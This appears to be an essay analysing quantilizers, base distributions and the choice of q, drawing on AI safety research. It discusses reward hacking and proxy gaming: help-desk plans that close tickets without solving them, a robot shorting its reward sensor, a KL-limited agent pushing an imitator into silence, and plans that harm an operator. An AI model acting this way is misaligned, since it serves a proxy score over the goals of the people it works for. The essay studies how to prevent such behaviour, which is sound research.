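The chord problem has three answers because each way of describing the chord weights the possibilities differently. This suggests testing any count of possibilities by describing them another way, without changing the mechanism that chooses among them, and checking whether the number changes.

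The original help desk at q = 0.1 keeps three plans: the script, the stock reply and the shared repair. Suppose the stock reply comes in 1,000 wordings that score the same and share its mass of 0.019 equally. We could just as well split the repair into 1,000 versions that differ only in the order of some trivial steps.

| How we list the plans | Plans kept | Bypass plans as a share of the list | Bypass share under γ |
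|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original table | 3 | 67% | 20% |
| Stock reply as 1,000 wordings | 1,002 | 99.9% | 20% |
| Shared repair as 1,000 versions | 1,002 | 0.2% | 20% |

Someone who gives each plan equal weight can get almost any answer by choosing how finely to divide the plans. But the quantilizer carries out a bypass one day in five no matter how we list them.

The test works for continuous quantities too. Suppose a machine sets Sue's speed by drawing a number uniformly between 50 and 100. The chance of a trip of less than an hour and a half is 2/3, and it stays 2/3 when the trip is described by its duration t. The distribution of durations isn't flat. Its density is 2/t² for t between 1 and 2, so shorter trips are more likely, and the area under it from 1 to 1.5 is again 2/3. The answer is 1/2 only if someone replaces this density with a flat one. Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing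 Bertrand's paradox*, call the property at stake labelling invariance and interpret Bertrand's paradox as a proof that uniform probabilities lack it.

Chords also pass the test when a physical process draws them. Shackel mentions birds that fly over a circular flower bed, each tracing a chord from where it enters to where it leaves. How often the chord is long depends on how the birds fly. As Shackel says, such cases don't defend the principle of indifference, because they don't use it. That is also why they are the right model for a quantilizer.

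The scores have to stay fixed along with γ. Suppose the shared repair, which scores 80 on average, consists of two plans with a mass of 0.04 each: repairing the login server, which scores 96, and repairing a printer driver, which scores 64. If the quantilizer scores them separately, the login repair moves ahead of the stock reply, which scores 95. At q = 0.05 the top fraction then contains the script (0.001), the login repair (0.040) and only 0.009 of the stock reply, so the bypass share falls from 40% to 20%. Scoring the plans separately changes the quantilizer itself, not just the description of its options, because it now ranks two plans that it used to treat as one. Its risk therefore changes too.

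The two kinds of count can differ even more. Suppose 1,000 distinct plans make up the top 1% of γ, and 990 of them are bypasses. Together the bypasses have a mass of 0.001 and the ten honest plans have 0.009, so an average honest plan is about 900 times as likely as an average bypass. A quantilizer that samples from this top 1% in proportion to γ has a 10% chance of choosing a bypass, even though 99% of the plans are bypasses.

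A machine that picks one of the 1,000 plans uniformly has a 99% chance of carrying out a bypass. A quantilizer that draws from γ at q = 0.01 has a 10% chance. Both figures are correct and can be checked by running the machines. In 1,000 runs, the first should carry out about 990 bypasses and the second about 100. The indifference objection doesn't apply to either figure, even though the first comes from equal weights, because those weights describe how the machine works and not what someone doesn't know about it. The objection would apply to someone who didn't know which machine was running and either quoted 99% because most of the plans are bypasses or averaged the two figures to get 54.5%.

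Belrose and Pope themselves reason this way when they know the mechanism. They describe a hospital planning system that asks a language model for N plans and picks the one with the lowest predicted risk of a malpractice lawsuit. They say the system's behavior depends on how the model's distribution over plans interacts with the scoring. They expect a large N to produce plans that fool the classifier, such as having the staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate, rather than plots to hack the server. Such plans count as bypass actions in this subject, and Belrose and Pope predict them from the base distribution and the proxy without appealing to indifference.

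### Atoms or actions

In a short exchange under Demski's post *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, two people count under different distributions without noticing. The post is about systems that are uncertain what people value and hedge by averaging many candidate scores. Demski doubts that this makes it safe to optimize hard. The candidate scores will mostly agree on familiar plans, about which people have given feedback. But there are many more unfamiliar plans, and a strong search may find odd ones that score highly under most candidates and terribly under a few. In the comments, Demski adds that wanting a system to stay with familiar plans leads fairly directly to quantilization.

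One commenter disagrees. As the commenter understands it, a quantilizer picks at random from the top X% of actions, so if most possible actions are unfamiliar, most of the top X% could be too. The commenter also appeals to the fragility of value, the thesis that a world can lose nearly all its worth if a few important things are wrong. If every possible configuration of the Earth's atoms were ranked from best to worst, most of the top 1% would still not be worth much.

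The claim about atoms is surely true. Suppose one configuration in 10¹⁰⁰ is worth having. Even if all of these are in the top 1%, they make up only one in 10⁹⁸ of the configurations there, since keeping only the top 1% makes any configuration at most 100 times likelier. A machine that drew uniformly from the top 1% would wreck the planet, and anyone who built a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution over configurations should expect the same result.

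Demski replies that the base distribution covers actions, plans or policies, not arrangements of atoms. The relevant picture is a robot that sends random commands to its motors, not one that skilfully steers the planet into a random state. On the first point, Demski answers that the designer is meant to choose a base distribution that makes familiar actions very likely, so it doesn't matter that there are more unfamiliar ones.

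The probability that the Earth ends up in a given configuration is the total probability of the actions that would put it there. If γ describes a technician's working day, nearly all the probability goes to configurations in which the office is still standing and some tickets are closed. Configurations in which the planet is scrambled get none, however many there are, because nothing a technician does at a keyboard leads to one. Under Huemer's restriction, even someone who had to guess the probabilities would assign them to actions rather than to arrangements of atoms, because the actions explain where the atoms end up.

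The reply has limits, some of which Demski points out. Drawing from γ keeps a system in familiar situations only if its own actions are the main thing that could lead to unfamiliar ones. That might be true if it were the only powerful AI system in existence, but Demski doesn't claim this assumption is entirely reasonable.

It is also not enough for γ to be about actions. At a help desk, for example, γ might be random typing on a 50-key keyboard, where a shortcut of five keystrokes closes every ticket. Random typing begins with the shortcut about once in 312 million tries. A particular 200-character reply that solves a customer's problem is 50¹⁹⁵ times less likely. At any ordinary q, the quantilizer types harmless nonsense and closes nothing. If q is small enough for it to close tickets, it closes them almost entirely by the shortcut, and the bypass share is close to 100%. Nobody could dismiss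 this figure as a product of indifference, because random typing on that keyboard really does have these probabilities.

### Where indifference can return

A designer can know that γ fixes the weights without knowing what the weights are. For example, γ may be definite because it is defined as whatever the technicians do, but the designer may not know how much probability it assigns to the bypass plans, and may then guess.

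Suppose the company audits 98 days and finds no bypasses. Huemer treats problems of this form by giving equal weight to every possible value of the unknown chance. After i clean days in a row, the probability that the next day is clean is then (i + 1)/(i + 2), which is called the rule of succession. With i = 98, this probability is 99%, so the estimated mass of bypasses is 1%.

If we instead give equal weight to every possible sequence of clean and bypass days, the probability of a bypass on the next day is 50% however long the audit lasts, because each day is like a new toss of a fair coin. The philosopher Schwarz makes the same point with 1,000 ravens: if every colouring that fits the evidence is equally likely, then after seeing 100 black ravens we should still be almost certain that some of the rest are not black. Huemer prefers the rule of succession, which gives equal weight to every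 possible chance of a bypass, because the chance explains the sequence.

Smithson objects that this assumes the chance stays the same over time. An audit's results are equally consistent with a chance that changes as soon as the audit ends. Suppose we give equal prior weight to a stable chance and to the hypothesis that the technicians will bypass the goal on every day after the audit. The 98 clean days can't favour either hypothesis, so the probability that the next day is clean falls from 99% to just under 50%. The example is extreme, but people do behave differently when they know someone is checking.

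Even if the chance is stable, the figure of 1% depends heavily on the starting assumption, because the audit found no bypasses. If the true mass is 0.1%, as on the retrained help desk, the limit γ(B)/q at q = 0.01 is 10%, but the company will calculate 100% and may reject a setting it could have used. The quantilizer still has a definite chance of a bypass, whatever the company assumes, but the company has a poor estimate of it.

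Indifference can also come in earlier, when the designer chooses γ. A designer who can't think of a reason to favour any plan may list 1,000 of them and give each the same probability. If 990 are bypasses, a machine that draws from the whole list carries out a bypass 99% of the time. If a colleague had entered the 990 as a single template with many variants, the list would have had 11 entries and the figure would have been about 9%. Each figure is correct for the machine it describes. The indifference objection defeats the belief that equal weights made γ neutral and therefore safe, because an arbitrary choice about how to list the plans determined how the machine behaves.

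The third case is the hardest to notice. A company often has no explicit list of plans, so it trains a model on records of its technicians' work and uses that model as γ. In the earlier example, γ gave editing the ticket database a probability of zero, but a learned model usually gives at least some probability to actions missing from its records. The quantilizer will sample according to the model's actual probabilities, even if the designer assumes the probability of such actions is negligible, as may happen.

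Counting neither supports nor refutes this assumption. If every way of extending the records to new situations were equally likely, the model would be useless in those situations. The addition networks solve new problems, so this is the wrong way to reason about training. But their success doesn't show that the model is safe to quantilize. A network can do very well on new addition problems while getting a few wrong, and a quantilizer selects for rare actions with high scores. If a model wrongly puts 0.1% of its probability on bypasses with the highest scores, they fill the whole selection at q = 0.001, as they can on the retrained help desk. Demski raises a similar concern about learned scores. Feedback can correct an error that a system meets often, but it provides little information about extreme values that the system has rarely encountered.

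## How to choose the base distribution

A quantilizer draws only from the top-scoring actions in its base distribution, so a designer has to compare the mass of bypass actions there with the mass of actions that score as well and serve the goal. Choosing a base distribution with very few bypass actions overall is not enough. Suppose the original help desk is the company's main office, and a branch office has stricter rules.

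| Plan for the day | Tickets marked resolved (U) | Main office | Branch office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve tickets in order of arrival | 40 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Solve the quick ones first | 55 | 0.300 | 0.394 |
| Find a shared fault and repair it | 80 | 0.080 | 0.001 |
| Send a stock reply and close the ticket | 95 | 0.019 | 0.004 |
| Run the script | 100 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The branch technicians bypass the goal on 0.5% of days, compared with 2% at the main office, but they almost never make the shared repair. If the company wants a plan that scores 80 or more, it must keep either the top 10% of the main office's distribution, where a fifth of the plans are bypasses, or the top 0.6% of the branch's, where five sixths are bypasses.

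At q = 0.1, the branch has the lower bypass share, 5%. But the quantilizer spends 94% of its days on the quick tickets and solves an average of 52.5 problems a day, compared with 64 for the main office. No other value of q raises the branch's average above about 54.

The designer should first decide what score the job requires. Among actions that score at least that much, let b be the mass that the base distribution γ gives to bypass actions, and g the mass it gives to goal-serving actions. The bypass share is b/(b + g), and the best γ is the one with the lowest ratio of b to g. If some bypasses do far more harm than others, the designer should weight each by the harm it does.

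This criterion also guards against a way of making γ look safer than it is. Suppose the company puts 99% of γ's mass on a plan to do nothing all day and the other 1% on the main office's distribution. The bypass mass falls from 2% to 0.02%. But the plans that score 80 or more now make up only 0.1% of γ, and a fifth of that is still bypasses. To get the same plans as before, the company would have to lower q from 0.1 to 0.001, and the risk would be the same as before.

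Carey points out in *When to use quantilization* (2019) that quantilizing is better than copying γ only if some fairly common actions do much better than average. The shared repair is such an action in the main office, but the branch has almost no actions like it.

### Random strings

A designer with no list of plans might define γ by generating random strings of bits and running them as programs. A random string begins with a particular program of n bits with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a short program is far more likely than a long one. With this γ, a quantilizer performs about as well as an optimizer that picks the best program of at most log₂(1/q) bits, which is about 20 bits when q is one in a million.

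If q is 2⁻ⁿ, the quantilizer does at least as well as the best program of at most n bits. That program has mass at least 2⁻ⁿ, enough to fill the whole top fraction by itself, so everything the quantilizer might draw scores at least as high.

In the other direction, the optimizer can reach the lowest score in the quantilizer's top fraction with about log₂(1/q) bits, plus a fixed number of bits for a pseudo-random number generator. The generator produces a fixed list of draws from γ, and the optimizer specifies a good program by its position on the list. That position is around 1/q, because about one in every 1/q draws lands in the top fraction. One more bit typically gets the optimizer into the better half of that fraction.

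The argument holds only up to a constant number of bits, which can matter when q is large. It still shows that this choice of γ offers little protection beyond keeping the optimizer's output short. In the earlier example of random typing, the five-keystroke shortcut takes about 28 bits to specify, and the 200-character reply takes about 1,129.

Whether quantilizers are any better than limiting a system's output depends on γ. Some people conclude from the point above that they are no better, and the field had already considered limiting output and found it unsatisfactory. Suppose people steer a coffee-making robot by joystick and succeed half the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 that draws from their attempts is like an imitator of those people plus an optimizer that contributes two bits, which is enough to pick the best of four human attempts but not to produce a program that no human would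 have entered.

Another way to avoid modelling people is to give less weight to actions with larger estimated effects on the world. This would keep out plans to seize resources. But on the help desk, these weights could favour bypasses such as a stock reply, which changes the world much less than a repair to a shared server.

### High-reward states

Equal weights can work well if the designer applies them to the right things. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt and colleagues apply them to states. As described earlier, their agent visits all n states, up to k of which may show a false reward, and settles in one drawn uniformly from those that show a reward of at least δ. Each of these states is equally likely to be drawn, so it is correct to count corrupt states equally.

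The guarantee needs several assumptions besides the limit on k. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, so there are no traps, and it must be able to stay in any state. High rewards must also be common: for every δ between 0 and 1, at least a share 1 − δ of the states must have a reward of δ or more. For example, at least half of the states must have a reward of 1/2 or more.

At least (1 − δ)n states then pass the threshold, and the chance of settling in a corrupt one is at most k/((1 − δ)n). In an honest state the agent gets at least δ per step. Since nobody can get more than 1, its average loss compared with an agent that knows the true rewards is at most

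1 − δ(1 − k/((1 − δ)n)).

The limit is lowest at δ = 1 − √(k/n), where it equals 1 − (1 − √(k/n))². This minimum is 0.06 when 0.1% of states are corrupt (the figure given earlier), 0.19 when 1% are, and 0.53 when 10% are.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Everitt and colleagues prove that if any reward could be false in any way, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible agent. In their example, a robot gets the maximum reward for standing in the shower, where water short-circuits its sensor. If it bakes cakes instead, it can't rule out that the reward for cakes is the false one. Even when few states are corrupt and high rewards are common, an agent that tries to infer the true reward can do almost as badly as possible, because it settles on one state and that state may be corrupt.

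Another example shows why the agent draws states rather than actions. One action leads to an honest state with a reward just below 1, and all the others lead to the same corrupt state, which shows a reward of 1. With 100 actions, an agent that picks an action at random ends up in the corrupt state 99% of the time. A quantilizer that picks one of the two states at random ends up there half the time.

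Staying in one state is rarely possible, so Everitt and colleagues also define an agent that chooses among policies. Each candidate policy must collect its reward from a set of states that no other candidate uses, and the agent picks each policy with probability proportional to the size of its set. If a thousand policies all exploit the same corrupt state, at most one of them can be a candidate. Everitt and colleagues offer this version for theory only, since finding such sets takes far too much data and computation.

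By the b-to-g criterion, uniform weights on states are a good choice if uncorrupted high-reward states greatly outnumber corrupt states. But in many real tasks, rewards are sparse. If 0.1% of states are corrupt and only another 0.1% are uncorrupted and have a high reward, the chance of settling in a corrupt state can be 50%.

### What people do

MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a person is to perform them. This filters out plans that nobody would think of, plans that people think of and reject, and plans beyond human ability. It doesn't filter out bad habits, such as closing unsolved tickets on Friday afternoons.

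Taylor's bound is relative to the base distribution γ, so Carey lets the teacher leave a fault out of the score if it almost never occurs in the demonstrations. The teacher should still penalize faults that the demonstrators commit often, because the quantilizer may make these up to 1/q times as frequent.

The company can apply this advice by subtracting reopened tickets from its count. Suppose customers reopen 80 of the 95 tickets that the stock reply closes, so its score drops to 15, while the script also blocks reopening and keeps its score of 100. At q = 0.1, the top fraction of the main office's distribution now consists of the script (0.001), the shared repair (0.080) and part of the plan to solve quick tickets first (0.019). With the same technicians, the bypass share falls from 20% to 1%, and the average number of problems solved rises from 64 to about 74. A designer who can't find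 a better γ may therefore be able to find a better proxy instead.

Carey tested human demonstrations on three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately flawed proxy:

- In Mountain Car, a car between two hills has to reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewards being far to the right. The optimizer stayed on the right-hand hill.
- In Hopper, a simulated robot has to move forward without falling, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. The optimizer leaned forward and fell over.
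- In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's own score, but the designer doesn't want the player to trap the ball between two bumpers. The optimizer trapped it there.

The quantilizers beat the optimizer on the true score in all three tasks. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation in Hopper, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applies only to Video Pinball, so this pattern doesn't follow from it. Carey had expected the result in Hopper because the demonstrations with the most forward lean were also better than average on the true score. Some of the shortfall in the other tasks may come from training, since the quantilizers learned from samples of the demonstrators' behaviour and only approximated their intended distribution. With five runs per method, these results are modest evidence that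 the quality of the high-scoring demonstrations matters.

Human behaviour can also be too predictable to quantilize. If a very accurate model is nearly certain what a technician will do tomorrow morning, nearly all of γ's mass will be on one plan, and the quantilizer will choose it at almost any q. One remedy is to vary things that shouldn't affect the decision, such as the order of the options or what the technician read beforehand, and use the resulting spread of choices as γ. This can make the decisions worse if the things varied do matter, as room temperature does when someone is deciding whether to wear a jacket.

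### A generative model of people

Nobody can write down the distribution of human actions, but a language model can learn an approximation from text. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn considers telling such a model that it is a good person who wants to accomplish a given task, then asking it for a plan. Best-of-N sampling from these plans approximates a quantilizer.

With N = 1, the system is about as safe and capable as a random good person. It is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve open problems in quantum chemistry, because both are rare under γ. A larger N makes the system more capable by making it choose plans that are less likely under γ. The model might write the plan of a gifted biologist on the best day of their career, or the plan of a deceptive AI pretending to be that biologist. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its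 generative model to the extent that it is more powerful.

Quantilization also takes a lot of computation. Drawing a thousand plans to keep one takes a thousand times as much as drawing a single plan, and adds only about 10 bits of selection. Jermyn suspects that the money for this computation would be better spent on a larger model with more training. Taylor had proposed a way to gain more benefit than risk, which MIRI calls targeted-impact quantilization. It requires low impact only within a restricted domain, and Jermyn couldn't see how the resulting procedure differs from ordinary quantilization.

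A commenter on Jermyn's essay objects that quantilizers were never meant to make generative models safer, only to be safer than systems built in other ways, for tasks where the training distribution is safe and light filtering is enough. The commenter considers an unsafe training distribution a more serious problem than the trade-off between filtering and safety. The count supports this, because moving from q = 0.1 to q = 0.05 at most doubles the share of bypasses, while a model that learned from the wrong technicians could have ten times as many near the top.

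The prompt itself filters the distribution of human text. Carey remarks in *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021), a page of brief notes, that a prompted language model is like a quantilizer with a very low q, equal to the probability p that a human would write the prompt. The prompt can make a continuation at most 1/p times as likely as it was among all human texts, which matches a quantilizer's cap of 1/q. For a prompt that one text in a billion contains, Taylor's bound permits a billion times the expected cost of ordinary human writing. Keeping only the top 1% of the resulting plans raises the bound to 100 billion times.

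A designer can avoid these enormous factors by treating the prompted model as γ. At q = 0.01, the bound is then only a hundred times the expected harm under γ, but the fact that ordinary human writing is mostly harmless is no longer much evidence that this expected harm is low. Suppose 2% of the people who write plans would bypass the goal, and they describe themselves as good people three times as often as everyone else. Among plans that begin with such a description, the proportion of bypasses is then 0.06/(0.06 + 0.98), or about 6%, so a prompt meant to make γ safer nearly triples the probability of a bypass.

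Recent research on language models also finds that the base model matters a lot. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies methods such as best-of-N sampling and defines reward hacking by the threshold beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy reward and the distance from the base model keep rising. Huang and colleagues find that even with an ideal N, best-of-N sampling is optimal only if the base model covers good responses very well, so they propose a more cautious selection rule whose performance doesn't get worse as N grows.

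Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge responses by how often they win pairwise comparisons. Under this measure, best-of-N sampling is still open to reward hacking, but they give a variant that provably eliminates the problem. A better selection rule can keep a larger N from doing harm, but it can't select good responses that the base model almost never produces.

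### What an imitator can't rule out

A learned γ usually gives some probability to actions that people never take. The main research on this concerns a method similar to quantilization, in which a language model is trained to maximize a reward minus a penalty for moving away from γ. The penalty is usually the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of the new probabilities to γ's. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows that the best policy under this penalty gives each response y a probability proportional to γ(y)·exp(R(y)/β), where R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty.

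Results about KL limits matter for quantilizers because a quantilizer's KL divergence from its base distribution γ is also limited. A quantilizer gives no action more than 1/q times its probability under γ, so the divergence is at most ln(1/q). For q = 1/22,000, this is about 10 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a limit can fail if γ is a model of trusted people. Training makes the model give reasonable probability to what people do, but doesn't force it to give zero probability to what they never do. Suppose the technicians never edit the ticket database, but the model predicts they would do so once in a thousand days. A system that copies the model exactly has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite KL divergence from the technicians.

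The problem is worst in new situations. One hypothesis is that technicians behave as in the records until the building first loses power, and from then on do whatever maximizes the ticket count. If the records contain no power cut, this hypothesis fits them exactly as well as the hypothesis that technicians always behave as recorded. More data from normal days can't count against it. Smithson's objection to the clean audit has the same form.

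Cohen and colleagues turn this into a theorem about an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis and gives a program of length L a prior weight of 2⁻ᴸ. Adding "until this event, then maximize the score" to a hypothesis lengthens its program mainly by the code needed to describe the event and the score. If that takes 20 bits, the altered hypothesis keeps about a millionth of the original's weight. A system that maximizes a score within a KL limit can exploit this weight if the limit is only about 14 nats. The limit it needs doesn't depend directly on how much data the imitator has seen. More data leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

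A quantilizer that draws whole policies from this imitator has the same weakness once q is as low as one in a million.

One experiment tested for the effect in Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that was close to the state of the art at the time. The agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unmodified model wrote the student's. The agent earned more reward when an automatic classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. With a KL budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, so that the student said nothing either. The first few silences used most of the budget. After that, the unmodified model assigned a high probability to more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently.

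A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. The authors find it implausible that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. So the agent was probably further from real teachers than from the model of them. When GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared the transcripts, it chose the unmodified model's teacher over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

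The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that a system can use a small budget to push an imitator into simple behaviour that people don't exhibit. The theorem also requires that the policies with nearly the highest reward be simple because they maximize reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that silence is simple for other reasons. Their idealized imitator can't run on any real computer.

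One proposed imitator keeps several hypotheses about the demonstrators and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three plausible hypotheses about the technicians give the script probabilities of 0.001, 0.0002 and 0, and give the shared repair 0.09, 0.08 and 0.07. The imitator gives the script 0 and the repair 0.07. Its probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that it asks a human for help.

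If the correct model is among the hypotheses, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the technicians do. A quantilizer that keeps each action's probability below 1/q times the imitator's therefore satisfies Taylor's bound relative to the technicians. Requests for help also become rare over time, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. However, nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. The authors suggest that several separately trained models might be a step towards it, but hesitate to rely on them where a catastrophe is possible.

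### What an action does when the quantilizer takes it

Even with a perfect record of human actions, a designer can misjudge which ones serve the goal. People choose their actions based partly on what they know, and a system that copies those actions may not have that knowledge.

Suppose a hospital wants patients to go home well, and 40 out of every 100 have recovered by the second day. The doctors examine everyone and discharge only those 40, because they have already recovered. In the records, every patient with an early discharge order recovered, so a designer who classes actions by what accompanied them will wrongly conclude that discharge orders always serve the goal.

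A quantilizer could draw from the overall frequencies of the doctors' orders without seeing the examination results. Its base distribution then gives a discharge order a probability of 0.4. If the proxy is the number of beds free by the evening, the quantilizer discharges everyone at q = 0.4, and 60% of its orders send home a patient who is still ill. The bypass share is therefore 60%, though we would expect zero from the records.

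Taylor's bound still holds, but it is relative to a different figure from the one in the records. A system that drew from γ without selecting would discharge 40% of patients regardless of their health, and 24% of all patients would go home ill. Dividing 0.24 by q gives exactly 60%. The expected cost under γ is the cost when the system itself draws from γ, which an audit of the doctors doesn't measure.

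The same check applies to the ranking. In *When to use quantilization*, Carey defines a quantilizer as ranking actions by the score they would achieve if the system carried them out. Suppose the hospital switches its proxy to recovery within a week and trains a model to predict it from the doctors' orders. The model will score discharge highly, since all the discharged patients recovered. But discharging an ill patient doesn't make them better, so discharge would rank lower if the model estimated its effect.

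The hospital can fix both problems by giving the system the examination results and setting γ to the doctors' choices for patients with the same results. The probability of a discharge order is then zero for a patient who is still ill, so the quantilizer can't draw one at any q. This works only if the results include what the doctors relied on. If they also relied on how a patient looked or moved without recording it, some patients with the same results will differ in ways the system has no data on, and it may still send home people whom the doctors would have kept.

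## How to choose the fraction and the length of plan

Once the designer has a base distribution, they still have to choose the fraction q and how much the system decides in a single draw, which could be one ticket, a day's work or a month's work.

The researcher Stuart Armstrong pictures a typical set of actions in which most are mediocre and do little harm, a smaller number score better and still do little harm, and far fewer score highest but do a great deal of harm. The top fraction is full of mediocre actions if q is too large and contains only the harmful ones if q is too small. With some proxies, every high-scoring action is harmful, so no value of q helps.

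The original help desk shows the first two cases. At q = 0.5 the quantilizer solves 54 problems a day, ten fewer than at q = 0.1, and at q = 0.02 it has only bypass plans to choose from. For the third case, suppose the company counts only tickets closed within a minute of arrival. Nobody solves a problem that fast, so every honest plan scores zero and only the stock reply and the script score higher. Lowering q then only makes bypasses more common, and the company's best option is to copy its technicians or find another proxy.

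Armstrong also considered keeping every action whose score is within some percentage of the maximum. This keeps fewer mediocre actions but is more likely to leave only harmful ones. On the help desk, keeping scores within 10% of the maximum leaves the script and the stock reply. The 1/q bound on harm also no longer holds, because the actions near the maximum may have almost no mass under the base distribution.

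Capping the score makes safety less sensitive to the choice of q. In Armstrong's example, a system gets credit for one paperclip and none for more, and the tools to make one are left within reach, so at least one safe plan scores close to the maximum. If the help desk gives no credit beyond 80 tickets, the shared repair ties with both bypass plans. A quantilizer that splits ties by base weight then has a bypass share of 20% at every q of 0.1 or less.

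A reader of *When to use quantilization* compares this to grading teachers pass or fail on their students' test scores, where good teachers who expect to pass don't need to teach to the test. The reply is that the teachers might all exploit the measure as far as they can, and then nothing limits the amount of counterfeit performance. A fixed γ does limit that amount, because its plans don't change in response to the grading.

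### When a smaller fraction stops paying

The earlier guarantee is the average score minus k/q, where k is the most the proxy can overestimate true value on average under γ. A designer who knows k can use this guarantee to calculate q. Lowering q raises the average score but also raises the loss k/q. If k is zero, the designer can safely maximize within the support of γ.

If k is above zero, the best q can be found by starting with the highest-scoring actions and adding the next one down as long as its score is above the current guarantee. Each addition pulls the guarantee towards the new action's score, so the guarantee rises until the next score is below it. On the help desk, k is 1.905 and the guarantee at q = 0.1 is 64. The next plan, the quick tickets, scores only 55, so the company should stop at 0.1. If the company knew only that k was at most 4, the guarantee at q = 0.1 would be 43,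 and adding the quick tickets would raise it to 52 at q = 0.4, the best q in that case. Once k is above about 8.8, copying the technicians has the best guarantee.

*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* recommends setting q from the proxy's known reliability, because we don't know the cost function or how much cost is too much. The designer can estimate the reliability by checking the proxy against examples held back from training. Purely theoretical upper limits on error can be very loose. One such limit for a classifier of handwritten digits is 16%, but its actual error is about 1.8%. If the company overestimated k by the same proportion, it would get about 17 and conclude that it should copy its technicians.

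The designer could instead try several values of q and look at the results. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* states a theorem that, under methods such as best-of-N sampling, the true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. This would let a designer stop looking after finding a peak.

The theorem is too strong as stated, because it allows any bounded true reward. Suppose the only useful plans are those that score in the top 0.001%, or in the top 10% but outside the top 0.1%. Best-of-N sampling then picks a useful plan 10% of the time at N = 1, 91% at N = 100, 10% again at N = 10,000, and nearly always at N = 1,000,000. The theorem needs a further limit on how true reward varies with the score. Without one, a peak shows only that nearby settings are worse.

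Experiments on simulated robot arms found that selection can be too strong or too weak. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model propose N short movements and used a deliberately flawed simulator to select the one with the best predicted score for progress and safety. When the robot had to put down a banana, raising N from 5 to 50 increased the share of runs with a safety violation from 40% to 80%. They ran each setting only ten times and highlighted this task as one of those that showed the effect most clearly.

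Across the 60 test cases, raising N from 1 to 75 increased safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, about half the gain from a perfect simulator. Choosing randomly among the 75 movements, while favoring higher scores, worked better than always taking the top one. With one type of flaw, it raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0%. Choosing almost evenly lost most of the benefit, and no single setting was best for every type of flaw.

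### How a rare step comes to dominate a long plan

A harmful step can be so rare in γ that it seems safe to ignore, and still appear in nearly every long plan that succeeds. Thomas Kwa devised a game that shows how. A system has to build a tower by placing a brick at each of N steps, with a human operator standing by. At every step, independently of the others, γ gives these probabilities:

- a normal brick, 1/4;
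- a wobbly brick, 1/4;
- pressing a button that kills the operator and also places a normal brick, p = 10⁻²⁰;
- doing nothing, 1/2 − p.

The system picks only among plans that succeed, with probability proportional to γ. It is therefore a quantilizer with a pass/fail score and a q equal to the total mass of the successful plans under γ.

In the first version of the game, wobbly bricks hold as well as normal ones. A plan succeeds if it places a brick at every step. The probability of doing so at one step is 1/2 + p, or 1/2 without the button. The chance that nobody dies, given success, is therefore

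(1/2)ᴺ / (1/2 + p)ᴺ = 1/(1 + 2p)ᴺ.

This stays above one half until N reaches about 3.5 × 10¹⁹.

In the second version, the operator is clumsy and will knock over the tower if the system places any wobbly brick while the operator is alive. The only harmless way to succeed is to place a normal brick at every step, which has probability (1/4)ᴺ. A harmful plan that first presses the button at step k must place normal bricks before then, but can place bricks of either kind afterwards or press the button again. Its probability is

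(1/4)ᵏ⁻¹ · p · (1/2 + p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ.

Dividing this by (1/4)ᴺ gives 4p(2 + 4p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ. Adding up these terms for every k from 1 to N, as a geometric series, gives the odds of harm to no harm among successful plans:

4p[(2 + 4p)ᴺ − 1] / (1 + 4p).

For such a small p, this is almost exactly 4p · 2ᴺ. The odds pass 1 to 1 at N = 65 and 99 to 1 at N = 72, and reach about 1,500 to 1 by N = 75. Keeping the odds below 1 to 1 for a tower of 1,000 steps would require a p below about 2⁻¹⁰⁰², which no realistic safety training could achieve.

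The odds double with each extra step because a plan that has used the button can place either kind of brick from then on, while a harmless plan can place only one kind. If the button works only on the first turn, the odds pass 1 to 1 only one step later, at N = 66. With a smaller advantage per step, the odds still grow, but more slowly.

| Version of the game | Growth in the odds per step, once N is large | Steps until harm is more likely than not |
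|---|---|---|
| Wobbly bricks always hold | none beyond a steady addition | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Any wobbly brick brings down the tower | × 2 | 65 |
| Each wobbly brick has a one in five chance of bringing it down | × 1.11 | 409 |
| Any wobbly brick brings it down, but γ places one only 1% of the time and otherwise a normal one | × 1.01 | 4,124 |

The simple limit γ(B)/q is over 100% in both of the first two versions, because so few plans succeed at N = 75. The true chance of harm, however, is about 1.5 in 10¹⁸ in the first and over 99.9% in the second. To tell the two versions apart, the designer has to work out what the harmful step makes possible afterwards.

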